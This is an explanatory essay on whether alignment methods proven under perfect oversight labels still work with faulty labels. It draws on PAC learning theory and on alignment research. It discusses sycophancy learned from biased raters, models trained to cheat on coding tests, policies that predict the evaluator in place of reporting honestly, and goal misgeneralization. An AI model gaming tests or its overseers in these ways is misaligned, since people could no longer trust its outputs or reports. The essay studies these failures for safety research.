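# Does solving an alignment problem with perfect oversight labels help solve it with faulty ones?

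## Perfect labels, faulty labels and what it means for a result to carry over

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Many alignment methods train an AI on judgments of its answers. A person marks an answer as good or bad or picks the better of two, or a second program scores the answer in the person's place, and training then changes the AI so that it earns better judgments. An *oversight label* is any judgment used to train or check an AI, whether it is a class label, a preference, a reward or a judge's decision. Researchers who design such methods often start by assuming *perfect oversight*, meaning that every oversight label is correct, so that they can study one difficulty at a time. No real source of labels is always correct, which raises the question of whether a method that works with perfect labels also helps with faulty ones.

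The same question has come up many times in learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what an algorithm can infer from examples and how much data and computation this takes. The field's standard model, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, also began with labels that were always right. Theorists then allowed errors in the labels, one problem at a time. A noise-free result *carries over* if some method, old or new, still solves the same problem with faulty labels. Only some results carry over, and identifying them requires a few definitions.

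### A filter and two guarantees

Suppose an online marketplace wants a filter for messages between buyers and sellers. Human raters read several thousand messages and label each one "acceptable" or "unacceptable", where "unacceptable" should mean an attempt at fraud. The messages and their labels form the *training sample*. The *learner* is the algorithm that uses this sample to pick a rule for judging new messages. The set of rules it can choose from is its *hypothesis class*. A very small class might contain only rules that block a message if it includes any phrase from a list of at most fifty. The class of a large neural network contains every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights.

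The *error* of a rule h is the probability that it contradicts the label of a fresh message from the same source as the sample. With x for the message and y for its label,

err(h) = Pr( h(x) ≠ y ).

Labels are *realizable* if some rule in the class fits every one of them exactly. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, write down what a learner must achieve in this case. For any ε and δ above zero, and given a large enough sample, it must return a rule h with

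Pr( err(h) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the highest error rate the marketplace will accept, and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it because of an unlucky sample. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the filter contradicts at most one label in a hundred.

In *agnostic* learning no rule need fit the labels. The yardstick becomes OPT, the error of the best rule in the class, and the learner must come close to it:

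Pr( err(h) ≤ OPT + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the best phrase list contradicts 7 per cent of the labels (OPT = 0.07), an agnostic learner with ε = 0.01 has to contradict at most 8 per cent, without knowing OPT beforehand. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) chose the word "agnostic" for its root, "not known", because the designer no longer assumes that the labels have a simple explanation. When OPT is zero, the agnostic guarantee is the same as the realizable one.

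### Correct labels and a large enough class

Realizability means that the true rule lies in the learner's class. It is separate from the correctness of the labels, and either can fail while the other holds. The PAC model, as described in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), makes both idealizations at once by assuming that some target rule from the class generates every label.

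Suppose that one of the fifty-phrase lists captures fraud correctly, but the raters mislabel a random tenth of the messages. The rate of wrong labels, η, is then 0.1. Even the correct list disagrees with a tenth of the labels, and no list does better, so OPT is also 0.1. The error comes from the raters rather than the class of lists, so the marketplace should hire more careful raters or collect several verdicts per message.

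Now suppose the marketplace's raters make no mistakes, so η = 0, but no list of blocked phrases can fully capture the standard they apply. For example, a list containing "wire the money" blocks both "Wire the money today", which is an attempt at fraud, and "Never deal with anyone who asks you to wire the money", which is a warning against it. If the best list misjudges 7 per cent of messages, OPT is 0.07 even though every label is right. Reducing that error would take a richer class of filters, since the raters are already perfect.

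Agnostic learning covers both failures because it makes no assumption about where the labels come from. Goldberg and colleagues write that it allows "both noise and model misspecification", where misspecification means that the truth lies outside the class. But OPT does not separate the two, so a developer who sees that no rule in the class gets below 7 per cent error cannot tell from that number alone whether to retrain the raters or enlarge the class.

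### Fitting the labels and matching the truth

Both guarantees measure error against the labels, but the people running the marketplace care about fraud. How well error against the labels reflects error in identifying fraud depends on how the raters go wrong.

*Random error* is a wrong label that occurs by chance, independently of the content of the item. The slips of the button are an example, and with them a good fit to the labels does mean a good fit to the truth. Kanade (2017), in *Agnostic Learning*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, gives the conversion, and the reason behind it is short. Let c be the true rule and d the share of messages on which h departs from c. Where h and c agree, the label contradicts h with probability η. Where they differ, it does so with probability 1 − η. Adding up,

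err(h) = (1 − d)η + d(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)d.

This is smallest at d = 0, so the true rule is also the best fit, and OPT equals η. A learner that comes within (1 − 2η)ε of OPT is therefore within ε of the truth. To get within 0.05 of the truth at η = 0.1, the marketplace needs a learner that comes within 0.04 of OPT. At η = 0.4 the learner must come within 0.01, which takes about sixteen times as many labels, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that margin. At η = 0.5 the labels are random, so the learner can't recover the true rule from any number of them.

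A *systematic error* is a wrong label that depends on a feature of the item, so it recurs and a learner can pick it up. Suppose the raters catch crude frauds but pass all courteous frauds, which make up 8 per cent of messages, and the filter's class now contains both "block fraud" and "block fraud unless it is courteous". The rule with the exception agrees with every label, so OPT is zero, the labels are realizable, and the learner can meet the stricter of the two guarantees with a filter that lets every courteous fraud through. The true rule fits the labels worse because it contradicts 8 per cent of them. Collecting more labels from the same raters only makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule.

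Raters are seldom that consistent, and errors that depend on the item need not mislead the learner. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) gave each item its own probability of a flipped label. They proved that if all these probabilities are below one half, the classifier that best fits the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. So if raters pass 40 per cent of courteous frauds, a flexible learner with enough labels will still learn to reject them, because most of the verdicts on them are right. If raters pass 60 per cent, the best fit to their labels passes all of them. When every flip probability is below one half, a classifier's excess error on clean labels, meaning its error above the best possible, can still be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on the noisy ones, where ρ is the highest flip probability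 of any item. This factor is 5 when ρ is 40 per cent and 50 when ρ is 49 per cent.

The theorem also needs an unrestricted class, as Menon and colleagues warn in a footnote. Suppose the filter can choose only between two imperfect rules. Rule A's only error is to pass every courteous fraud. These make up 8 per cent of messages, and raters mislabel 40 per cent of them. Rule B's only error is to misjudge a different 5 per cent of messages, which raters always label correctly. B is more accurate, but A contradicts 4.8 per cent of the labels (0.6 × 8) and B contradicts 8.2 per cent (5 + 0.4 × 8), so the learner picks A. With correct labels it would have picked B. If the class had included the true rule, the learner would have picked it even with the faulty labels, because it contradicts only 3.2 per cent of them. The faulty labels do harm here only because the class is restricted, and checking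 the rules against those labels would not reveal the harm.

### How human raters err

Research on label noise has names for these cases. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses the term symmetric noise for random error in which every label flips with the same fixed probability. Instance-dependent noise is systematic and varies with the item. Class-conditional noise falls between the two because it depends only on the item's true label, as when raters miss frauds more often than they flag honest messages as fraud. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) predicts that random errors will be fairly easy to correct and that errors on items people find hard will be harder to correct.

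Human errors seem to have structure. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treated labelling as a measurement and split its error into parts due to the item, the annotator and the moment. Four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other. Errors varied most from item to item, and less between annotators and between occasions. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, though that figure deserves some caution because ambiguity was measured from the annotation patterns themselves. A more important limit is that the analysis took the annotators' consensus as the truth, so an error that most annotators share, such as passing courteous frauds, would count as a correct label. Errors of this sort are the ones that change the best-fitting rule.

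These are also the errors that worry alignment researchers. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that raters err in regular, predictable ways, so the best predictor of their verdicts also predicts their errors. The usual example is sycophancy, an AI's habit of telling users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer and the AI then trains to score well with that model. If raters favour answers that affirm their own stance, the learned reward favours agreement. The analysis sets aside the noise of finite samples, so collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not fix the problem.

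According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a learner would take up such an error instead of averaging it away because a simple heuristic like flattery removes a large amount of the training loss at once. The loss is the penalty that training reduces. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar case about errors caused by the state raters are in while they work. Neural networks often withstand a good deal of random corruption, but errors that all push in one direction survive standard training, and the paper infers that a reward model is likely to learn them. Experiments are needed to determine how much a given model does so.

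### What can happen when errors come in

A method that solves a problem without errors may still work when there are errors, but less well. The problem may instead remain solvable only with a new method or more resources. Or it may become infeasible, meaning that no known method is fast enough to be useful, or impossible.

Choosing the rule that fits the most labels often still works with faulty labels. If the class of rules is unrestricted and the flip probabilities are below one half, this method still approaches the correct rule, and the loss is the factor that Menon and colleagues computed.

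A learner that works by elimination fares worse. It discards every rule that contradicts any label and returns one of those left. Perfect labels never eliminate the true rule, but at η = 0.1 that rule has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty labels. The learner can instead count how many labels each rule contradicts, but this takes more data. Kanade illustrates the difference with coins. It takes about 1/ε tosses to tell a coin that never lands heads from one that lands heads with probability ε, but about 1/ε² to tell a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one that does so with probability 1/2 − ε. At ε = 0.01, that is about a hundred tosses against ten thousand. Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, turned working with totals into a general technique. The learner never sees individual examples, only estimates of averages, such as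 the share of messages with a certain phrase that raters marked as bad.

Sometimes the learner lacks knowledge of how the raters err. Suppose they miss 60 per cent of frauds of every type and never condemn an honest message. The filter that best fits their labels blocks nothing, because most frauds of each type are labelled "acceptable". A learner that knows the raters never condemn honest messages can instead block any type of message they condemn with any regularity, even if they do so only 40 per cent of the time. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states the condition that makes such repairs possible: for every item, the probability of missing a fraud and the probability of condemning an honest message must add up to less than one. The label is then informative about each item, rather than merely agreeing with the truth on average.

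If raters approve every fraudulent message that is courteous, the condition fails and no algorithm can succeed, because the labels are identical to those from a marketplace where such messages really are acceptable. A problem is infeasible, by contrast, when the labels contain the answer but finding it would take too much computation. For example, a parity rule labels a string of bits by whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. With perfect labels, a learner can find the subset by solving linear equations. When some labels are randomly wrong, Kanade notes, most theorists believe the problem is so hard that cryptographers have built codes on it.

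Whether a result carries over must therefore be asked separately for data, computing time and the target itself. The answers can differ for the same class, as they do for halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that adds up weighted features of an item and compares the sum with a threshold, such as a filter that gives each suspicious phrase a score. Hopkins and colleagues prove that if a class is learnable from realizable labels, a moderately larger sample is enough to learn it agnostically, and this includes halfspaces. In computing time, however, halfspaces are a standard example of failure. They are easy to learn from realizable labels, but learning them agnostically is NP-hard if the learner must return a halfspace, so no fast general algorithm exists for such a learner unless P = NP.

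The goal can change unnoticed when a result is extended to faulty labels. Kearns and colleagues compare agnostic learning with a model of malicious errors, in which an adversary supplies a share of the examples and the goal is still to get close to the true rule. In agnostic learning, the goal is to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class on whatever labels arrive. A theorem can therefore extend a noise-free result to arbitrary labels and still give no protection against courteous fraud. There may also be no single true rule to get close to. Chew and colleagues give the example of "You're being ridiculous", which one annotator calls offensive and another does not, and both keep their answers when they look again. A learner can fit the mixture of their labels as closely as the sample allows, but the people who deploy the filter have to decide whose standard it should follow.

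## Why some alignment research begins with perfect oversight

Researchers who assume perfect oversight expect to account for raters' mistakes later. Other alignment researchers set aside a different difficulty, such as limited computing power or the chance that a single bad decision is disastrous. Their arguments for setting a difficulty aside, and their disagreements about when doing so is fair, also apply to assuming perfect labels.

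### Low-stakes alignment

In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) defends working on one part of the problem. He argues that solving that part is progress, and that researchers who get stuck on it would probably have got stuck on the whole problem too, so they are at least "stuck on something easier". He adds that people who expect every idea to solve the whole problem tend to abandon each one, since no single idea handles everything.

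The part he chose is alignment when decisions are *low-stakes*, meaning that no small number of them matters much. Only the AI's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The marketplace's fraud filter fits this description because one missed fraud costs somebody a little money and the marketplace can retrain the filter next week. Decisions are not low-stakes for an AI that could seize control of its own training before anyone reacted.

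Low stakes make *distribution shift*, the change between the cases an AI trained on and the cases it meets later, tolerable. When fraudsters change their wording, the filter does badly until raters label the new messages and it adapts. If each mistake does little harm, the total harm during that period is also small.

Christiano states the goal as a bound. The AI makes T decisions in sequence. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if it outputs y at step t and behaves as people want at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference that one output can make to this utility, and k the delay, in steps, before the AI can learn from new data. The AI's total utility should then fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

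O(ρk√T).

The average shortfall over T decisions is of order ρk/√T, so it shrinks as the AI stays in use. With k = 100 and constants left out, it is a tenth of ρ after a million decisions and a hundredth after a hundred million. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as everything at stake, and the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it.

A perfect judge appears at only one step of the argument. Suppose someone could compute every U_t exactly and train the AI on it. Taking k = 1, and writing y*_t for the output of an aligned model, the total shortfall is

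Σ_t [ U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t) ].

Each term measures only the damage from one decision, because U_t assumes good behaviour afterwards. Training can reduce these terms one by one, and standard results on online learning bound their sum at order √T. Those results hold for convex losses, which have no false minima where training can get stuck, and for a fixed target model. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Christiano argues informally that poor optimization would hinder aligned and unaligned models alike. He also grants that nobody can compute the true utilities, since some consequences take years to appear.

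In the post, then, he idealizes the stakes. He assumes exact utilities only to show that, once stakes are low, a good enough objective would suffice. He wants to work on finding that objective, including for decisions people cannot evaluate. He doesn't think this problem is harmless. Even in a world where every large change had to happen in thousands of small steps, an AI could do great damage if people understood none of the steps.

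Opinions differ on how much of this subproblem remains unsolved. One reader who reviewed the post some years later thought existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on it, though without expecting anything like a proof. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Jacob Pfau calls existing oversight methods inadequate even if AIs never deceive anyone. Pfau argues that developers have no good training objective for tasks where no human labels exist, so they train on tasks they can check and hope that the behaviour extends to the others. Christiano meant to isolate this same difficulty, so the reviewer's verdict looks premature.

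### Unbounded analysis

Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends a similar strategy that ignores limits on computing power. In *unbounded analysis*, researchers work out what program would solve a problem on an impossibly large computer. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching through every legal continuation of the game. No computer could finish that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what kind of work a chess program had to do.

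Yudkowsky thinks alignment is still where chess was in Poe's time, because nobody could write down a program that would be a safe and beneficial AI even with unlimited computing power. Until someone can, he argues, questions of efficiency are premature. He also describes how starting from unlimited computing power can go wrong. In his example, a philosopher defines the ideal chess program as one that always plays the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and represents that quantity with a Greek letter, but gives no way to calculate it. The paper would look rigorous but leave the whole problem of choosing good moves unsolved.

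The value of assuming perfect oversight depends on which question the researcher is asking. The assumption removes a distraction if the hard part of alignment is, for instance, predicting how a trained model behaves on cases nobody labelled. But if the hard part is working out which behaviour people would endorse on reflection, a perfect judge assumes that problem is already solved. Shannon's chess search differs in that anyone could write it out as a program, while a perfect judge is simply assumed to have the right answers.

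*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) uses the strategy to find hard problems. Data and computing power are both growing fast, so the post treats a problem as easy if more of them would solve it. It argues that researchers should look at the problems that would stay hard even with unlimited amounts of both. Christiano has argued that inferring people's goals from their behaviour is one such problem, because people make mistakes. The reasoning relies on *relaxation*, which means removing a constraint from a problem. Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed version, so the relaxed version cannot be harder.

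Applied to labels, this argument works in only one direction. A method that tolerates up to 10 per cent wrong labels also works when none are wrong, so if no method succeeds with perfect labels, none succeeds in general with faulty ones. But a method that succeeds with perfect labels may still fail with faulty ones. In the elimination and parity examples from the previous section, the solution to the relaxed problem breaks at the first few errors. The failure of a single method is also weak evidence, as johnswentworth says in reply to a commenter, because a different method may avoid the trouble. Research with perfect labels is therefore most useful when it finds a failure that no method can avoid.

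### Failures that survive correct labels

*Goal misgeneralization* is the main candidate for an alignment problem that can remain even with perfect oversight. A model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal nobody intended, even though all its training feedback was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where developers give the model a goal that poorly represents what they want.

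The first demonstrations came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

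Counting coins is a poor way to measure this failure, because an agent running to the right will hit many of them by accident. In the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, against 55.5 per cent for a baseline that ignored it. Even that small gap may be only because the standard agent was better at staying alive.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that nobody had designed to go wrong. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for each correct visit, lost reward for each wrong one, and could see its past reward. In training, an expert bot often accompanied it, visiting the spheres in the right order and dropping out at a random point. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

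At test time the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order and never dropped out. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next while the reward it could see kept falling, and it scored far below an agent that moved at random. In another test they flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck does little harm, but following the anti-expert was much worse because the agent was so good at it. Every reward in training had been right, but none of them distinguished "visit the spheres in order" from "follow your partner", because the partner had always visited the spheres in the right order.

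Outside such a controlled world, it is hard to tell whether a model failed because its labels were faulty or despite correct ones. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early chatbot that OpenAI trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the labels were at fault. The paper leaves the matter open. Such ambiguity is a good practical argument for experiments with perfect labels, which rule out faulty labels as the cause. Shah and colleagues also admit that they built many of their examples to show failure despite correct labels, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

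More recently, researchers have studied which unintended goal a model will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. They trained most agents in two stages, first on one goal and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the others. Shape mattered more than colour, and goals from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. So even when every reward is correct, an agent's goal can depend on the order in which it receives the rewards.

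A better training method might avoid what happened to these toy agents, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad family of methods cannot guarantee it. The paper considers how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that people cannot observe. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every one right. A model trained on these labels could learn to say whether the code works, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies agree on all the training code and differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no errors in training but would make errors on some other set of cases. A training method that selects on behaviour alone, and does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally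 in training, may return the one that predicts the evaluator.

The theorem shows that correct labels allow an honest policy without ensuring one, but it does not give the probability of getting one. Real training has its own biases, which might favour the honest policy. The theorem also does not cover methods that look inside the model. A companion result shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal for the training objective in all situations predicts the evaluator, and none of them is honest. This result does not cover weaker agents, which might fail to learn the pattern of mistakes.

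Goal misgeneralization appears only in new situations, but Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, produced a failure on the same kind of problem the model was trained on. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one. They then kept 146 solutions, all honest, and trained the model on them with the instruction removed. On new problems of this kind, the model cheated more often than it had before training. Training had reinforced the written reasoning as well as the honest answers, and half of that reasoning mentioned the tests, while about a third stated an intention to pass them.

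The effect has limits. Two stronger models that cheated a lot before this training cheated less after it, though still more than after ordinary training on the same solutions. Azarbal and colleagues also say that the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests today. Still, the experiment shows that a label can be perfectly accurate about an answer and miss part of what the model learns from.

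Errors can also return when a perfect source of reward is too expensive to consult throughout training. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* considers a case where developers instead use that source to train a cheaper reward model. The reward model would be wrong on some unfamiliar inputs, and the AI could learn to exploit those errors.

### Solutions that depend on the idealization

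If a method fails with perfect labels, that suggests it will fail with faulty ones too, but a method that succeeds with perfect labels may work only because they are perfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that illustrates this risk. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. Let α be the share of training mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner scores at most α below the best possible average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore produce this mouse whenever α ≤ ε, and the mouse will still run to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere in deployment.

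Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against an adversary that picks the mazes. *Regret* is the gap between the agent's score in a maze and the best possible score there. The adversary looks for the mazes with the most regret, and training tries to minimize that regret. A mouse that always runs to the corner soon faces mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that any agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible score under every distribution of the same mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this type misgeneralized less than standard training did, though they did not always find the policy the theorem describes.

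The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes that distinguish the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and note that real reward functions may well be wrong in such corner cases. The adversary would then measure regret with the wrong reward and could concentrate training on the mazes where the reward is wrong, which the theorem does not rule out.

In comments on the low-stakes post, Christiano discussed the general problem with Rohin Shah, who was later the first author of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization. Shah suggested that assuming the AI is trying to optimize the true reward would give an equally clean subproblem. Christiano asked what that would mean for a new kind of input, where several reward functions fit the training cases equally well. Shah then proposed a more precise version of the subproblem, which was to find a reward for which every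 optimal policy is good for people.

Christiano distrusted the assumption that an AI is optimal because it ignores the data and computing time needed to train one, and so allows methods that could never work. His example comes from debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge. An arbitrarily large debate tree contains every argument, every reply to it, and so on. An optimal debater can handle a tree of any size, but a real one could learn its way around only a tiny part. He also mentioned debates against random opponents who occasionally hit on a good rebuttal. A real learner might never encounter the rarest rebuttals, which a perfect optimizer would still take into account. He wanted to exclude such methods whatever the environment was like.

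Shah concluded from the exchange that, as a rule of thumb, an assumption about an input to the alignment problem is harder to exploit unfairly than one about a method's output, and Christiano agreed. Low stakes are an input because they are a property of the environment, while whether the AI optimizes well is an output because it is a property of what the method creates. If a real problem has low stakes and a method introduces high stakes of its own, that counts against the method. Christiano conceded that the separation is incomplete, since the utilities in his definition depend partly on the training procedure.

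Perfect labels seem to be on the right side of this line, because the raters exist before anyone chooses a method. But elimination depends on the same kind of assumption, and it still fails with faulty labels. The method also determines what the raters are asked. If a theorem assumes that every label is correct, it treats people who are reliable on short messages as infallible judges of thousand-page proofs, and a method can exploit this by sending them the proofs. A researcher who starts from perfect labels therefore has to exclude methods that exploit the assumption, as well as make sure the assumption is on the right side of the line. Often the only way to find out whether a method exploits it is to test the method with faulty labels.

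### What each programme sets aside

UK AISI's alignment team plans from the start for the difficulties that assuming perfect oversight leaves out. It drafts *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe to use, and turns their gaps into separate research problems. Its main example is training by debate. The team looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have some property given enough resources, including good human data, training time and network capacity. Pfau explains that theory should show that the debaters are honest once training has converged, and separate evidence should show that it has converged. The team also lists recurring human error as a problem. One member proposes replacing the unbiased judge with one who is wrong on an unknown share η of questions, and looking for protocols that report uncertainty when those errors could change the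 answer.

Even a complete proof of this kind would allow some failures. Learning theory typically guarantees good behaviour in all but a fraction ε of cases and treats the exceptions as random. The team warns that a capable AI might choose when to fail. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a 2025 list of open problems, adds that continued retraining bounds only the average loss, and asks how to deploy AI where one error could do large-scale harm. Christiano had put off that half of the problem in 2021 because he did not know how to formulate it.

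| Programme | What it assumes away | How it expects to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's low-stakes alignment | Any small set of decisions that matters greatly | Handle catastrophes as a separate problem, with help from whatever objective the first part yields |
| Yudkowsky's unbounded analysis | Limits on computing power | Turn each oversimplification into a new requirement, solve again, then look for a program that real computers can run |
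| johnswentworth's infinite-data arguments | Limits on data, computing power and prediction | Rely on growth in data and computing, and work on what stays hard |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues' minimax regret | Wrong rewards in rare situations | Develop methods that treat the goal as uncertain in those situations |
| UK AISI's safety case for debate | Scarce resources, failure to converge and, at first, biased human error | Gather evidence of convergence and design protocols for a judge who errs on unknown questions |

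## Theorems on data: noise-free learnability usually carries over

In ordinary classification, a learner that can learn a class of rules from perfect labels can also learn it from faulty ones, though it needs more of them. The theorem builds on work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the early 1970s, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1989) and then Haussler (1992) brought it into the PAC model. "Learnable" here means only that for every ε and δ, some finite number of labels is enough, however long the computation takes. The guarantee for faulty labels is the agnostic one, so it still does not protect against courteous fraud.

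### What the extra labels cost

Suppose the marketplace picks its filter from a class of N = 2^20 rules, about a million, and wants ε = 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). If some rule fits every label, the learner can work by elimination. A rule with error above ε survives m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule survives is therefore below N·e^(−εm), and this falls to δ when

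m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the marketplace that is about 1,700 labels.

With faulty labels even the best rule gets contradicted, so the learner has to compare totals. Suppose the sample is large enough that every rule's error on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error. The rule with the best score on the sample is then within ε of OPT, because it looks at most ε/2 better than it is and the truly best rule looks at most ε/2 worse. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a bad estimate for one rule at no more than 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding up over all N rules gives

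m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / ε²,

or about 350,000 labels, some 200 times as many. Most of the difference comes from dividing by ε² instead of ε. The size of the class matters much less, since doubling the number of rules adds about 70 labels in the first case and 14,000 in the second.

The factor of 200 is a worst case. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a learner whose error is the best possible, up to a constant factor, at every fixed value of OPT. The number of labels needed grows as OPT/ε² + 1/ε, leaving out constants. At ε = 0.01 and OPT = 0.07 this is eight times the realizable figure, and at OPT = 0.001 only a tenth more. A marketplace whose best rule fits nearly all the labels therefore needs few extra labels to allow for errors.

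### Uniform convergence

The calculation above fails for an infinite class, where ln N is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced ln N with what is now called the *VC dimension*, d, the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of filters that block every message longer than some cut-off is infinite, but its VC dimension is 1. These filters can block or pass any single message, but no cut-off blocks the shorter of two messages and passes the longer.

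A class that is learnable from perfect labels must have a finite d. If d were infinite, no number of perfect labels would be enough for every source of messages, because the labels a learner has seen need not constrain the ones it hasn't. A finite d gives the class *uniform convergence*, which means that a large enough sample gives a good estimate of every rule's error at the same time. The learner can therefore pick the rule with the fewest contradictions. This last step compares averages on the sample with averages over all messages, so it works wherever the labels come from.

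The number of labels needed in the agnostic case is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

as Zou (2026) notes in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, which extends the same rate to rules that leave some items undecided. Choosing the rule with the fewest contradictions achieves this rate. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits the final improvement to Talagrand's work of 1994. With perfect labels the same method is slightly wasteful. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) gives its cost as (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, and the logarithm is unavoidable for this method. It took until 2016 for Steve Hanneke to find a learner without it. The simplest method is thus the best possible in the worst case with faulty labels, but not with perfect ones.

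Uniform convergence is enough for learning but not always necessary. Hopkins and colleagues retell an example by Benedek and Itai in which the learner knows that the items are points drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Each rule marks either a finite set of points or the whole interval. One perfect label is enough here, since a finite set has zero probability of containing the drawn point. If the label is "marked", the answer is the whole interval, and otherwise a rule that marks nothing is right almost everywhere. But when the true rule marks the whole interval, the rule that marks only the sampled points fits every label and is wrong almost everywhere, however large the sample. The classical proof doesn't cover such classes, so for a long time it was unclear whether the theorem depended on a peculiarity of the PAC model.

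### A reduction in three steps

Hopkins and colleagues found a proof that doesn't use uniform convergence. It takes any learner A that works with perfect labels and builds an agnostic learner from it:

1. Draw a set of unlabelled messages, as many as A needs to reach error ε/2 with failure probability δ/2. Separately, draw a set of messages with the raters' labels.
2. Put on the unlabelled messages every pattern of labels that some rule in the class could produce. Run A on each pattern and keep all the rules it returns.
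3. From this list, return the rule that contradicts the fewest of the raters' labels.

To see why this works, let h* be the best rule in the class, with error OPT. Nobody knows h*, but it labels the unlabelled messages in some way, and step 2 tries that pattern along with all the others. On that run A receives perfect labels for the target h*. With probability at least 1 − δ/2 it returns a rule h′ that differs from h* on at most ε/2 of messages. A label can contradict h′ only if it contradicts h* or the two rules differ on that message, so

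err(h′) ≤ OPT + ε/2.

The list is finite, so step 3 compares totals as in the million-rule example. If the labelled sample estimates the error of every rule on the list to within ε/4, the rule with the best score has error within ε of OPT.

Let n be the number of unlabelled messages. There are at most 2^n ways to label them, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to n, so the labelled sample has to be of order (n + ln(1/δ))/ε². If the class has VC dimension d, a labelled sample of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough, which is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible.

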